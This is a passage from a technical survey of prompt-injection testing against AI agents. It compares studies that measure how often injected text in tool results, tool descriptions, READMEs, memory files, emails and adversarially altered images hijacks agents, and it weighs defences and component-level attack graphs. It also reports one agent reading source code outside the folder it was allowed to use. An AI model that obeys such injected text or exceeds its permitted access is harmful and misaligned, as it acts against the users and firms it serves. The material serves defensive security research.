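These rates depend on the attacker being able to study the agent as it works. When Rong and colleagues reused the attacks without that feedback, the success rate fell to 3.65% if they changed the goal of the user's task and to 2.78% if they assigned tasks at random.

One of their trials also shows a limitation of automatic checks. An agent refused to upload files to a suspicious service, but while investigating the service it inspected source code outside the folder it was allowed to work in. A check that looked only for the upload would have counted the trial as a complete success for the defence.

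MobileProbe first records an ordinary run of the agent. It identifies the screens where an outsider could place content and chooses one where the agent is about to make a consequential decision. It then generates varied attacks, discards those that look out of place and refines the rest, with a limit of 15 live runs per task. Jin and colleagues tested it on 83 cases using two entry points, ordinary text (such as a message or product review) and a fake dialog box inside an app. It succeeded in about 85% or more of cases against each of the three agents tested. Without the refinement step, its success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85.1% to 28.5%.

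The stronger attacker also changed which entry point looked weaker:

| Agent | Script, text | Script, dialog | MobileProbe, text | MobileProbe, dialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.6% | 2.6% | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with UI-Ins-7B | 10.6% | 5.1% | 78.0% | 95.7% |
| GUI-Owl | 40.9% | 27.4% | 78.8% | 92.3% |

Text was the weaker entry point for every agent when the attacks used scripts adapted from earlier benchmarks, but the dialog box was weaker when they used MobileProbe. Neither result establishes which entry point is weaker overall, because the two involved different tasks and different standards of success. A dialog attack succeeded as soon as the agent pressed "Accept", whereas a text attack generally had to produce the harmful result. The same standards applied to the scripts and to MobileProbe, however, so they don't explain why the order reversed.

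The tests on OpenClaw had a similar result. Against Qwen3.5-Plus, an earlier automated attacker called MUZZLE succeeded in 9.62% of the email cases, which made email the eighth most vulnerable of 11 scenarios. Conartist succeeded in 61.54% of the same cases, which made email the most vulnerable. A team that used only MUZZLE would have had little reason to start with email.

### What the public competition measured

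The 2026 competition seems to offer a ranking based on far more data. Across its 13 models, the success rate per attempt was 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use (working through screenshots) and 2.51% for coding. A firm might conclude that it should protect its tool-using agents first and its coding agents last.

The order doesn't hold for every model. Attacks succeeded more often in computer use than in tool use against Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% versus 8.9%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% versus 0.6%), although Dziemian and colleagues describe Opus 4.5 as the only exception. Three of the 13 models couldn't process images and weren't tested in computer use, so the overall rates for the three settings don't all cover the same models.

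The 18 tool-use, 15 coding and 8 computer-use scenarios also differed in more than the kind of agent, since each had its own task and harmful action. The coding scenarios used conversations from real coding tools, which the organisers suggest may have resembled the models' safety training. If so, the low rate for coding partly reflects how familiar the material was to the models.

Participants could switch between models and scenarios whenever they liked, so uneven effort is another difficulty. The published 95% confidence interval for tool use, 4.68% to 4.96%, can't correct for who attacked which models and scenarios. An interval that narrow treats every attempt as independent, even though one participant may have used the same trick hundreds of times.

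The attackers' unusually detailed knowledge may have helped them more in some settings than in others, so removing it could change how the settings rank by vulnerability as well as lower the attack success rates.

As in Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, the result depends on what is counted, here attempts or behaviours. About 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke 13 of the 37 behaviours (the scenarios that remained after the organisers excluded a preliminary round) at least once. The number of broken behaviours can rise but not fall as people keep trying. Participants broke all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they also made more attempts on it, about 19,600. The models all date from 2025, so these results do not describe the agents that a firm would choose in late 2026.

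### Why more successes need not mean more coverage

Many successful attacks may exploit the same weakness, so counting attacks doesn't measure how many weaknesses there are. The competition's organisers removed exact copies, but an attack with one altered word still counted as new. When they later compared a sample of the successful attacks, they found 63 near-identical versions of one template, all from a single participant. Together, these versions worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which is important evidence that one weakness can be widespread.

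He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks is more useful for training. They used two published programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one works. On 560 practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team then retrained the agent on each collection and attacked it with three methods it was not trained on.

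The team retrained the agents either by imitation, which teaches the model to copy correct actions, or by reinforcement, which rewards it for completing the user's task without following the injected instructions. They repeated the experiment with a second small model, Llama-8B. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks.

| Agent and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
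|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collections produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differences are only one or two tasks, and only the gap between 11 and 19 is large. The 40 tasks were also an unusual sample because the team picked them after simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse for training, but it shows that a much larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger agent.

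The suggested explanation is that once either program finds a trick that works, repeating it is the easiest way to earn its reward. Both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that the program could satisfy these measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure how varied the techniques were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques, and a language model then scored how well that list explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after early training, even as its number of successful attacks grew.

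PIPETTE, a program built by He and colleagues, gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that the current list doesn't explain. It reached a score of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, and its attacks produced the strongest agent in all four comparisons. But PIPETTE also collected more working attacks than either rival, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so its advantage could come partly from having more attacks. The researchers acknowledge that the collections differed in size and sampling, and that nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement. They don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause of the differences.

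Repetition can also distort a comparison between parts of a deployment. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks on the office assistant's inbox and 1,000 on its web pages. If the inbox attacks are all versions of one technique and the web attacks use twenty, the results depend on the techniques as much as on the entry points. The tester should therefore report the number of distinct techniques used on each part, as well as the number of attacks.

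*AutoPI* (2026) works through a fixed catalogue of injection techniques and measures how much of it has been covered. A tester can then see which techniques remain untried at a given entry point, which isn't possible with only a list of what the attacker happened to discover. The catalogue can't include techniques nobody has thought of yet, so a test with high coverage may still miss the one a real attacker uses.

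## Comparing entry points with the same attack

The tests on phone agents couldn't show which entry point was weaker, because the tasks and the standards of success differed. In a controlled comparison, the tester keeps the user's task, the attack text, the tools and the success check the same, and changes only where the text enters. For the office assistant, the tester would run the same session twice, with the attack text in a web page the first time and in the third-party tool's description the second time.

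Using the same attack text at every entry point makes the test less realistic. A paragraph that sounds natural in a tool description may look odd in a web page, and a real attacker would rewrite it to fit. The comparison therefore measures how much location matters for one piece of text. An entry point that resists that text may still be vulnerable to an attack written for it.

### Tool results and tool descriptions

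*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 13 models, using AgentDojo's four suites of tasks (banking, Slack, travel and office work). Each agent had access to a tool that the attacker controlled. The same attack text appeared at the end of the tool's output in half of the 6,830 runs and at the end of the tool's description in the other half.

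Averaged over all models, the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time through tool results and 31.5% through tool descriptions. The averages look similar only because large differences in opposite directions cancel out, as these six models show:

| Model | Success through tool results | Success through tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 32.0% | 33.7% |
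| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

A firm that tested only tool results would choose Gemini-3-Flash over GPT-4.1, but it would choose GPT-4.1 if it tested only tool descriptions. Sakib and colleagues compared all 78 pairs of their 13 models and found that the safer model changed between the two entry points in 35 pairs, or 44.9%. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's rank on tool results is a very poor predictor of its rank on tool descriptions. The reversal rate ranged from 38.5% in the travel suite to 57.7% in the office suite.

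Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 are extreme cases, and 16 of the 35 reversals involve one of them. Without those two models, reversals are less frequent, but 19 of the remaining 55 pairs (about 35%) still reverse.

All of these results come from a single attack template in which only the attacker's goal changed from task to task. When Sakib and colleagues removed parts of the template one at a time, on a subset of models that were weak to attacks in tool descriptions, the success rate rose from 42.2% to as much as 58.3%. Wording therefore affects the success rate, and nobody has yet checked whether a differently worded attack would rank the entry points in the same order. Models also differed even more in which attacker goals succeeded against them than in which entry point they were weak to.

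A small replication outside AgentDojo, using four models and four simple scenarios, gave mixed support. The attack again worked on Gemini-3-Flash only through tool descriptions (100% of the time, against 0% through tool results). It again worked more often on GPT-4.1 through tool results (100%) than through tool descriptions (50%). But the pattern reversed for Llama-3.3-70B. In the main study, the attack worked on it 32.3% of the time through tool results and under 5% through tool descriptions, while in the replication the figures were 25% and 75%. With 160 runs in total, this is weak evidence about Llama, but it suggests that a model's weaker entry point may depend on the setting.

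### Worst-surface risk

Sakib and colleagues define two quantities to measure what testing only tool results would miss. They call an entry point a "surface."

worst-surface risk = the higher of the two success rates

underestimation = worst-surface risk − success rate through tool results

The higher rate is taken separately in each suite and then averaged over the four suites. This is why Qwen3-32B's underestimation is 5.8 points even though its two overall averages are almost equal. Tool descriptions were its more vulnerable entry point in banking and office work, and tool results were in the other two suites.

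The mean underestimation across the 13 models was 9.1 points, but the median was only 1.4. Five models had an underestimation of zero because tool results were their weaker entry point in every suite. The underestimation was 65.8 points for Gemini-3-Flash and 29.4 for GPT-5.4, which together account for about four-fifths of the total. Testing tool results therefore gives a nearly correct figure for most of these models but a badly wrong one for two. The mean and median are of little use to a firm that runs one model, because it needs to know whether that model is one of the exceptions.

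The models to worry about are those with low attack success rates through tool results. Only Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 had rates of 10% or less. Two models are too few to support a general rule, but a buyer looking for the safest option on that basis would have shortlisted both.

Small underestimations may be noise, because chance will usually push up one of two uncertain rates, so the higher one tends to be a little too high. GPT-4o's underestimation of 1.4 points, which is the median, comes entirely from the travel suite, where the attack succeeded in 18 of 35 runs through tool descriptions and 16 of 35 through tool results. Worst-surface risk also covers only tested entry points, and a third might be worse than both of these.

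### Predicting the weaker entry point

Sakib and colleagues tested whether a model's weaker entry point on familiar tasks is also its weaker entry point on new ones, which would save work. For each model, they found the weaker entry point on three suites and predicted that it would also be the weaker one on the fourth, setting aside each suite in turn. The prediction was right in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%).

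If ties count as correct for both methods, always guessing "tool results" would have been right in 34 of the 52 cases (65%). The prediction's accuracy was modestly higher, but its 95% confidence interval (59.6% to 92.3%) includes 65%. For Qwen3-32B, the prediction was wrong all four times.

Attacking the predicted entry point succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for always attacking tool results and 46.5% for a tester who always knew which entry point was weaker. In the published results for each model, the entire gain over always attacking tool results came from Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. For the other 11 models combined, following the prediction did slightly worse than always attacking tool results. Prediction from past tasks seems to work well when one of a model's entry points is much weaker than the other, and poorly when the two are similarly vulnerable.

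Knowing which company made a model didn't help predict its weaker entry point. When Sakib and colleagues made the prediction using only other companies' models, the attack success rate fell to 30.5%, lower than it would have been without any prediction.

A few direct trials did better. The team ran five matched pairs of attacks for each model and suite, then attacked the remaining tasks through the entry point where more attacks had succeeded. This recovered 73% of the difference between testing tool results alone and knowing the more vulnerable entry point in advance. Ten pairs recovered 80%. For the office assistant, five pairs in each kind of session would mean 30 runs, few enough to repeat whenever the firm changes its model.

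### Whether the agent reads the text

Sakib and colleagues report successful attacks as a share of all runs, including any in which the agent never called the attacker's tool and so never saw the text it returned. The attack never succeeded in 403 runs against GPT-5.4, which could mean that the model resisted the text or that it didn't read it.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, deal with this by checking whether the exact attack text appeared in the material the agent retrieved and calculating the success rate only over the runs in which it did. On tasks built from AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 followed the text in 0.3% of those runs. This makes it more likely that the model's result of zero in the other study reflects real resistance to instructions in tool results.

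The two rates can point to different priorities. In the coding tests by Guo and colleagues, Gemini-3.1-Pro often obeyed instructions in a project's README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. But it opened the README and the project's to-do list in under 5% of its runs, compared with 77% to 88% for files of code and data. Even if an instruction in the README worked every time the model read it, the attack would succeed in fewer than 5% of runs. Suppose instead that an instruction in a code or data file works 67% of the time once read, which is Gemini's average over all the places tested in coding. Then at least

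0.77 × 0.67 ≈ 0.52

of runs would end in a successful attack. The README gives way easily but matters less, at least until someone asks the agent to read the documentation first. The coding tasks did encourage agents to look through the project's documentation before starting, so the other models may have read those files more often than they would in ordinary use.

When an agent reads the text but doesn't obey it, there may be no sign of an attack. In the tool-use tests, GPT-4o explicitly refused in 0.7% of the failed attacks it read. It ignored the text in 81.3% and tried but failed to carry out the attack in the remaining 18.0%. GPT-5.4 refused in 33.2% and ignored the rest. A firm that searched its logs for refusals would miss most of the failed attacks against either model.

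### Differences between files, messages and web pages

For their main experiment, Guo and colleagues built 30 long tasks in coding, tool use and office workflows. They made many of these by joining shorter tasks, so that an agent would visit many places in a single session. They tested eight agents, with 36 possible places for the attack text and 24 attack goals, and used the same template throughout to isolate the effect of location.

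For GPT-5.4 in coding, the differences were large. The table shows success once the agent had read the text, for four of the seven goals:

| Location of the text | List every file | Write insecure database code | Copy a system account file | Write biased code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| To-do list | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
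| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |

Guo and colleagues calculate that GPT-5.4 followed the text about 2.6 times as often when it was in the two documentation files as when it was in code or data files. They call this a "trust region effect", meaning that agents behave as if they trusted some parts of their surroundings more than others. The term describes only behaviour, since the team didn't examine what happens inside the models.

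Most of that gap comes from the first two goals. When the goal was biased code, code files were the most effective of the four kinds of file and the README didn't work at all. A tester who had tried only that goal would have concluded that the README was safe. On the three goals left out of the table, no file produced a success rate above 2%.

The tool description was the most vulnerable entry point for GPT-5.4, which agrees with Sakib and colleagues' results. The agreement is useful because the two teams used different tasks and attack text. However, it covers only GPT-5.4, the one model for which Guo and colleagues report tool-description results.

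The most vulnerable entry points varied by agent. In tool use, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages and reviews, where attacks succeeded 55% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of goal. For email, the range was 19% to 36%. Gemini-3.1-Pro was more vulnerable to calendar entries and documents in cloud storage. The lower success rate for email may not hold for a different agent or a more capable attacker, since Conartist succeeded with email against Qwen3.5-Plus.

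In the workflow tests, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in Slack messages and GitHub comments slightly more often than instructions in the team's wiki or issue tracker. In the largest test, with 1,440 runs, the rates were 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for the wiki and 1.4% for the tracker. Even the intervals for Slack and the tracker overlap slightly, so the order is tentative.

As an alternative to all this testing, Guo and colleagues tried asking GPT-5.4 which location an attacker should choose. It had no reliable advantage over a fixed list that ranked locations by their past success and ignored the details of the case. Given one attempt per tool-use case, GPT-5.4's choices succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for the list. GPT-5.4 did better on some of the workflow tests.

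### Beginning, middle or end

Guo and colleagues also moved the text within each file or message:

| Tests and model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Workflows, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |

The end was the most effective position in all three, but its lead in coding was a negligible 0.4 points. The only large difference was for GPT-4o, an old model. The suggested explanation is that text at the end is closest to the agent's next action. However, recency didn't help across documents in the 1,440 workflow runs, which put four documents in every possible order. The attack succeeded 6.8% of the time in the first document the agent read and 4.9% in the last. A tester with time for only one position should probably use the end, but there isn't much evidence that the choice matters for newer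 models.

### When the fixed text hardly works

Testers can use a fixed text to rank entry points only if it sometimes succeeds. In every kind of task, the template used by Guo and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in only 0% to 2.6% of the runs where the agent read it. At such low rates, differences between entry points can't be distinguished from random variation.

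Despite these results, the newer models may still have weak entry points. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-4o and then tried it on GPT-5.4 in 30 tool-use cases. It succeeded in 33.3% of them, while three standard templates failed every time, even when placed in the same locations. To compare entry points on a resistant model, the tester needs stronger attack text and has to use the same text at each entry point.

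Whether location or wording matters more depends on whether the task or the attack goal is new to the attacker. When Guo and colleagues attacked GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks, moving the template from a random location to a historically successful one raised the success rate from 38.8% to 77.1%, while improving the wording added less than 5 points. With unfamiliar attack goals, the better location added about 9 points and the better wording added 28.

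### A broader but less controlled test

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks with 56 attacks, planting the attack text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Without defences, the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, as judged by a language model.

Each attack in *INFUSE* has its own text and goal and runs only on tasks that offer a suitable place for it, so a difference in results between file names and terminal output could come from the attacks rather than the entry points. *INFUSE* also can't establish whether the text's position matters, because 50 of its 56 attacks add their text at the end.

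Test conditions can distort a comparison. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit had cut its runs short. An agent that stops early may never reach the attack text, or may read it and have no time left to act.

The software around the model also had a large effect. The main tests ran in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that lets the model issue one command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack from those tests in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second try even in Mini-SWE-Agent, since the team chose them because they had worked once. Even so, a ranking of entry points measured in a research program may not hold in the product a firm uses.

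Findings on session length differ. Guo and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 read the attack text, the attack worked in 23.8% of short coding sessions but only 10.7% of the longest ones. In *INFUSE*, models that took more steps on ordinary tasks were more vulnerable on average, but for any single model, the length of the run made almost no difference. The studies used different measures, so both findings could be right. It is safer to keep sessions the same length when comparing entry points.

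### Files that persist between sessions

An attack through memory has another stage, because the attack text has to get into a stored file before any session can read it. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied the plain-text files in which Claude Code and Codex keep project rules and user preferences. They tested two models in each system, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, using a fictional software engineer's workspace.

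In testing, it was difficult to make an agent overwrite its own memory files by showing it untrusted content. Once harmful instructions were in those files, however, they could affect both the current session and later ones. The main experiments start with the instructions already in place, so they measure what happens after the hardest step. An attacker may have an easier way to plant instructions than tricking the agent, because people share configuration files for these systems online, and a user who copies one adopts every instruction in it.

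The stored files also differ in how reliably the agent reads them. Both systems load one kind of instruction file automatically at the start of a session. The agent reads other files, such as notes on preferred software, only if it follows a pointer to them. The chance that a memory attack works in a given session is therefore

chance the text gets into the file × chance the agent reads the file × chance the agent obeys.

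Each later session gives the attack another opportunity without further effort from the attacker. A false note that works in 10% of sessions has about an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent sessions.

Gadgil and colleagues ran sequences of three sessions to test whether planted text survives. The first gave the attack a chance to work, the second was an unrelated task that might lead the agent to tidy its memory, and the third gave the attack another chance. Success and survival varied considerably between systems, models and attack goals. The results don't show which file is most vulnerable, because the team planted each goal in a different file. For example, they put instructions to expose a private key in an automatically loaded file, so a high success rate there could be due to either the file or the goal.

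### Defences at each entry point

A defence can also look better at one entry point than at another. Sakib and colleagues tested three defences on three models in the banking suite:

| Defence | Attacks through tool results | Attacks through tool descriptions | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
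| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request cut attacks through tool results by almost half but did not reduce attacks through tool descriptions. Spotlighting puts markers around outside content so the model can tell it apart from instructions. Sakib and colleagues say both defences substantially reduced attacks through tool results, but spotlighting reduced them by only 0.7 points. Neither defence treats a tool's description as outside content, which would explain why they fail against attacks through descriptions.

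The tool filter stopped every attack by withholding some tools' descriptions from the model. The agent can't call a tool it doesn't know about, so this is closer to removing the tool than to resisting the attack. With the filter, the agent also failed more than half of the ordinary tasks it could complete without it.

*INFUSE* reports much better results for markers. Labels that identified the source of each piece of content cut the average attack success rate on five models from 58.2% to about 26%. Instructions not to follow embedded commands cut it to 14.3%, while two separate models that screened for harmful content left it at about 44%. Nguyen and colleagues chose tasks on which the agents were most vulnerable, so the defences had more attacks to stop. Their models and labels also differed from those of Sakib and colleagues. These differences could explain the disagreement, but nobody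 has tested both kinds of marker under the same conditions. *INFUSE* also plants no text in tool descriptions, so it does not test whether labels or instructions would protect them.

### Is any entry point weakest for every model?

No entry point was weakest for every model. Averaged over the four suites, 9 of the 13 models that Sakib and colleagues tested were more vulnerable to attacks in tool results, and the other 4 were more vulnerable to attacks in tool descriptions. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested also differed in whether web pages, calendars or cloud documents were their weakest entry point.

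Attack text sometimes works best in places where an agent expects to find instructions, such as a README, a tool description or a memory file. GPT-5.4 fits this pattern, as does the finding that instructions already in memory files can steer later sessions. GPT-4.1 doesn't fit, since in the Slack suite the same text succeeded 96% of the time in tool results and 4% in tool descriptions. The pattern is a good reason to include such places in a test, but it can't replace the test.

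None of the four studies covers every entry point a firm might have. For example, they leave out text an agent receives in reply to a question it has asked.

If the office assistant ran on a model like GPT-4.1, the firm would have reason to begin with web pages. With a model like Gemini-3-Flash, it should begin with the third-party tool's description. Replacing one model with the other could reverse the firm's priorities even if nothing else in the deployment changed.

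## How an attack passes from one component to the next

An agent that reads attack text may still do nothing harmful, because the text often has to pass through several components before it leads to an action. Some deployments use a captioner to turn pictures into text for the language model. Others add a second model to check the first model's output. A tester who records only whether the whole attack succeeded can't tell which component let it through.

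*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE), a method for finding out how an attack passes between an agent's components. ARE represents the agent as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the outputs that one component passes to another. Two extra nodes stand for the environment and the end of the run. ARE gives each edge a weight measured in simulated attacks, whereas attack graphs built from rules show only which steps are possible.

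### Edge weights

For each output that passes along an edge, the tester works out the highest attack success rate it could cause if the attacker tampered with nothing further downstream. The weight of the edge is the average of these values over all runs:

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

Here e is the edge, c is the output passed along it in one run, AdvIn(c) is the highest success rate that output could cause, and E means the average. If the environment always responds to an action the same way, AdvIn(c) is either 0 or 1, so the weight is the share of runs in which the output carries the attack. Runs that don't use the edge count as 0.

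Suppose 80% of captions tell the language model to pursue the attacker's goal, and the model follows half of them. The edge from the captioner to the model has a weight of 0.8, because a more obedient model would have followed every one. The next edge carries the model's actions, and its weight is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Multiplying is valid here, unlike in ATAG's route scores, because the 50% applies only to captions that already carry the attack. The model halves the weight, so it protects the agent. Each weight depends only on what happens upstream, so the tester can replace the model without measuring the captioner's 0.8 again.

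### The captioner experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 200 tasks in simulated shopping, classified-advert and forum sites. The attacker was another user of the site, such as a seller, who could change only their own content. In the main attacks, the attacker altered one picture too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker's goals included making the agent add an item to the basket or report the wrong colour. Every run began on the page with the picture, so the results don't depend on whether the agent would have found it. The agents used models from 2024, so the figures are not a guide to current products.

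These are the results for GPT-4o:

| How the agent handled pictures | Captions carrying the attack | Runs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Separate open-weight captioner | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o wrote its own captions | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | – | 10% |

The separate captioner stopped almost none of the attacks, and nearly all the resistance came from GPT-4o. When the older GPT-4V replaced GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 67% of the time. A firm that looked only at the 31% success rate might not realise how much its safety depended on one model.

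GPT-4o acted on about a third of the adversarial captions from the separate captioner but half of those it had written itself. The captions' content may explain the difference. The attacker could tune the picture directly against the open-weight captioner, and many of the published captions from that attack are direct instructions. To attack GPT-4o's own captions, the attacker had to tune the picture on other models, and the published examples are mostly false descriptions, such as a black phone described as white. A model trained to ignore stray instructions might still act on a false description. The share of attacks that a component lets through therefore depends on the attack as well as the component.

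### Adding a component that checks the work

Wu and colleagues then added one of two components that usually improve an agent's ordinary work. An evaluator reads the record of a finished attempt and either accepts it or writes advice for a second attempt. A value function scores several possible actions, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. The team gave the added component the adversarial caption when simulating an attack on it, and a true caption otherwise.

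Without an added component, the attack succeeded in 31% of runs. With one, the results were:

| What the attack reached | With an evaluator | With a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Main model only | 25% | 26% |
| Main model and added component | 36% | 38% |
| Added component only | 8% | 8% |

The edge weights help explain the evaluator's figures. The main model made a harmful first attempt in 31% of runs. A clean evaluator let that attempt stand in 18% of runs, and harmful second attempts added 7 points, for a total of 25%. When the evaluator was also attacked, it accepted a harmful first attempt in 21% of runs and gave adversarial advice in another 6%. The total rose to 36%, and harmful second attempts accounted for the 15 points beyond the 21%. Even when the main model had only true captions, the attacked evaluator sometimes rejected good work and gave advice that led to a harmful action.

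The value function created a similar weakness. It led the agent to consider actions that the main model rated as unlikely, and a false caption could give a harmful action among them the highest score.

Whether a checking component helps therefore depends on how often an attack that reaches the main model also reaches the checker. If this happens in a share q of attacks, the success rate with an evaluator is

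25% × (1 − q) + 36% × q,

which exceeds the original 31% once q is above about 55%. For the value function, the threshold is about 42%. These thresholds are rough, since a difference of 6 points on 200 tasks is only 12 tasks. But if the checker reads the same captions as the model it checks, q will be close to 100%, and the agent would be safer without it. The same experiments can also be used to divide the blame between the two components with Shapley values, which a later section covers.

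If the firm added a second model to review the office assistant's outgoing mail, the reviewer should not see the incoming message, because one injected paragraph could mislead both models. The firm could give the reviewer only the clerk's request, the draft and the recipient's address, although the draft might still contain some of the attacker's text.

### Where to put a defence

A high weight on an edge shows that the components before it can't be relied on, so a defence belongs at that edge or after it. In the captioner experiment, the obvious place was between the captioner and GPT-4o, where Wu and colleagues tried several defences. Warnings in the system prompt didn't help, and rewording the captions reduced the attack's success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. The best defence had GPT-4o describe each picture separately and replace any caption that didn't match its description, which cut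 the success rate to nearly zero.

That result came from an attack designed for the old captioner. An attacker who knew about the defence would target GPT-4o's descriptions instead. Wu and colleagues had already measured a weight of 0.38 for those descriptions in the earlier experiment, so they could infer without another test that such an attack would succeed at most 38% of the time. This limit holds only for attacks no stronger than the one they had measured. The defence is also expensive, because 70% of the pages contained more than ten pictures and each picture needed a separate call to the model.

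### What the weights leave out

ARE handles a second attempt by adding another copy of the main model to the graph. This works for two attempts, but an agent that takes fifty steps would need a very large graph, because text it reads early can affect every later step. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) reports attacks on Claude Code and Codex in which injected text passed through files, memory, tool calls or helper agents before the harmful action. Within the allowed number of attempts, 505 of 837 planned attacks succeeded against Claude Code and 765 of 1,016 against Codex. All but 11 of the successes took at least two steps and left the user's task intact. These runs mixed normal and harmful actions, so knowing that a run contained an attack didn't reveal when a checker had enough evidence to intervene.

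The published graphs also cover only one session. *AgentTracer* (2026) suggests a way to link sessions. Its tool works backwards from a harmful action, and if the trail ends at a stored note, it can search older logs for the tool call that wrote the note. In an exploratory test on 45 cross-session attacks, the tool identified the entry point more than 85% of the time. It works best when the logs include the agent's reasoning. It doesn't estimate how often such an attack would work.

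Another difficulty is deciding which outputs carry an attack. A caption that orders the agent to buy something clearly does, but one that leaves out a scratch on a second-hand car is harder to classify. Testers who disagree about such cases will calculate different weights from the same runs.

A corrupted output may also have little effect on what the agent does. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 picture attack on a simulated shopping site and counted a success only when the browser clicked on the attacker's item. The attack succeeded in 8.9% or 9.3% of cases, depending on how the agent received the page. The model and the attack goals differed from those in the original test, so the stricter standard may not explain the whole drop from 31%.

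One reason for the low rates is a step that the graphs in the 2024 study leave out. Ordinary software extracts a short command from the model's answer and discards the rest, so an attack can corrupt the model's explanation without changing what the agent clicks. An attack that Han and colleagues designed to change the command succeeded in about 96% of the same cases. This is a worst case, since the attacker had the agent's code and the parameters of an older open-weight model. It still shows that an attack can fail because its effect isn't passed from one component to the next, even if none of the components would resist a better attack.

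No published study seems to have recalculated ARE's weights for models released in 2026. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a related approach, scoring three levels of hijacking separately on 360 attack pages. The separate scores show how far each attack gets and where a defence stops it, but they don't give a weight for each component.

### Attacking one action at a time

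*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides runs more finely. Its tool, AgentSeer, turns an agent's logs into two linked graphs. The action graph lists every call to the language model in order, and the component graph shows the agents, tools and memories involved. Testers can then attack a single action, much as they can with a threat snapshot.

The test deployment was a six-agent sales assistant that took 29 actions with GPT-OSS-20B and 27 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attacks tried to make the model comply with harmful requests it normally refused, which is different from indirect prompt injection. Prompts that had worked on the model alone succeeded 13% to 87% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B and 0% to 68% on Gemini, depending on the action. On Gemini, the average success rate was 28% for prompts in a user's message and 0% for prompts in a tool's message.

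The team also ran an automated attacker that revised its prompts to suit each action:

| Type of action | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All actions without tools | 37% | 15% |
| All actions with tools | 46% | 24% |
| Handing work to another agent | 67% | 35% |
| Running code | 51% | 30% |
| Looking up stored knowledge | 27% | 25% |

Tools made a difference of nine percentage points for both models, which Wicaksono and colleagues describe as a relative increase of 24% for one and 60% for the other. Handing work to another agent was the most vulnerable kind of tool use for both models.

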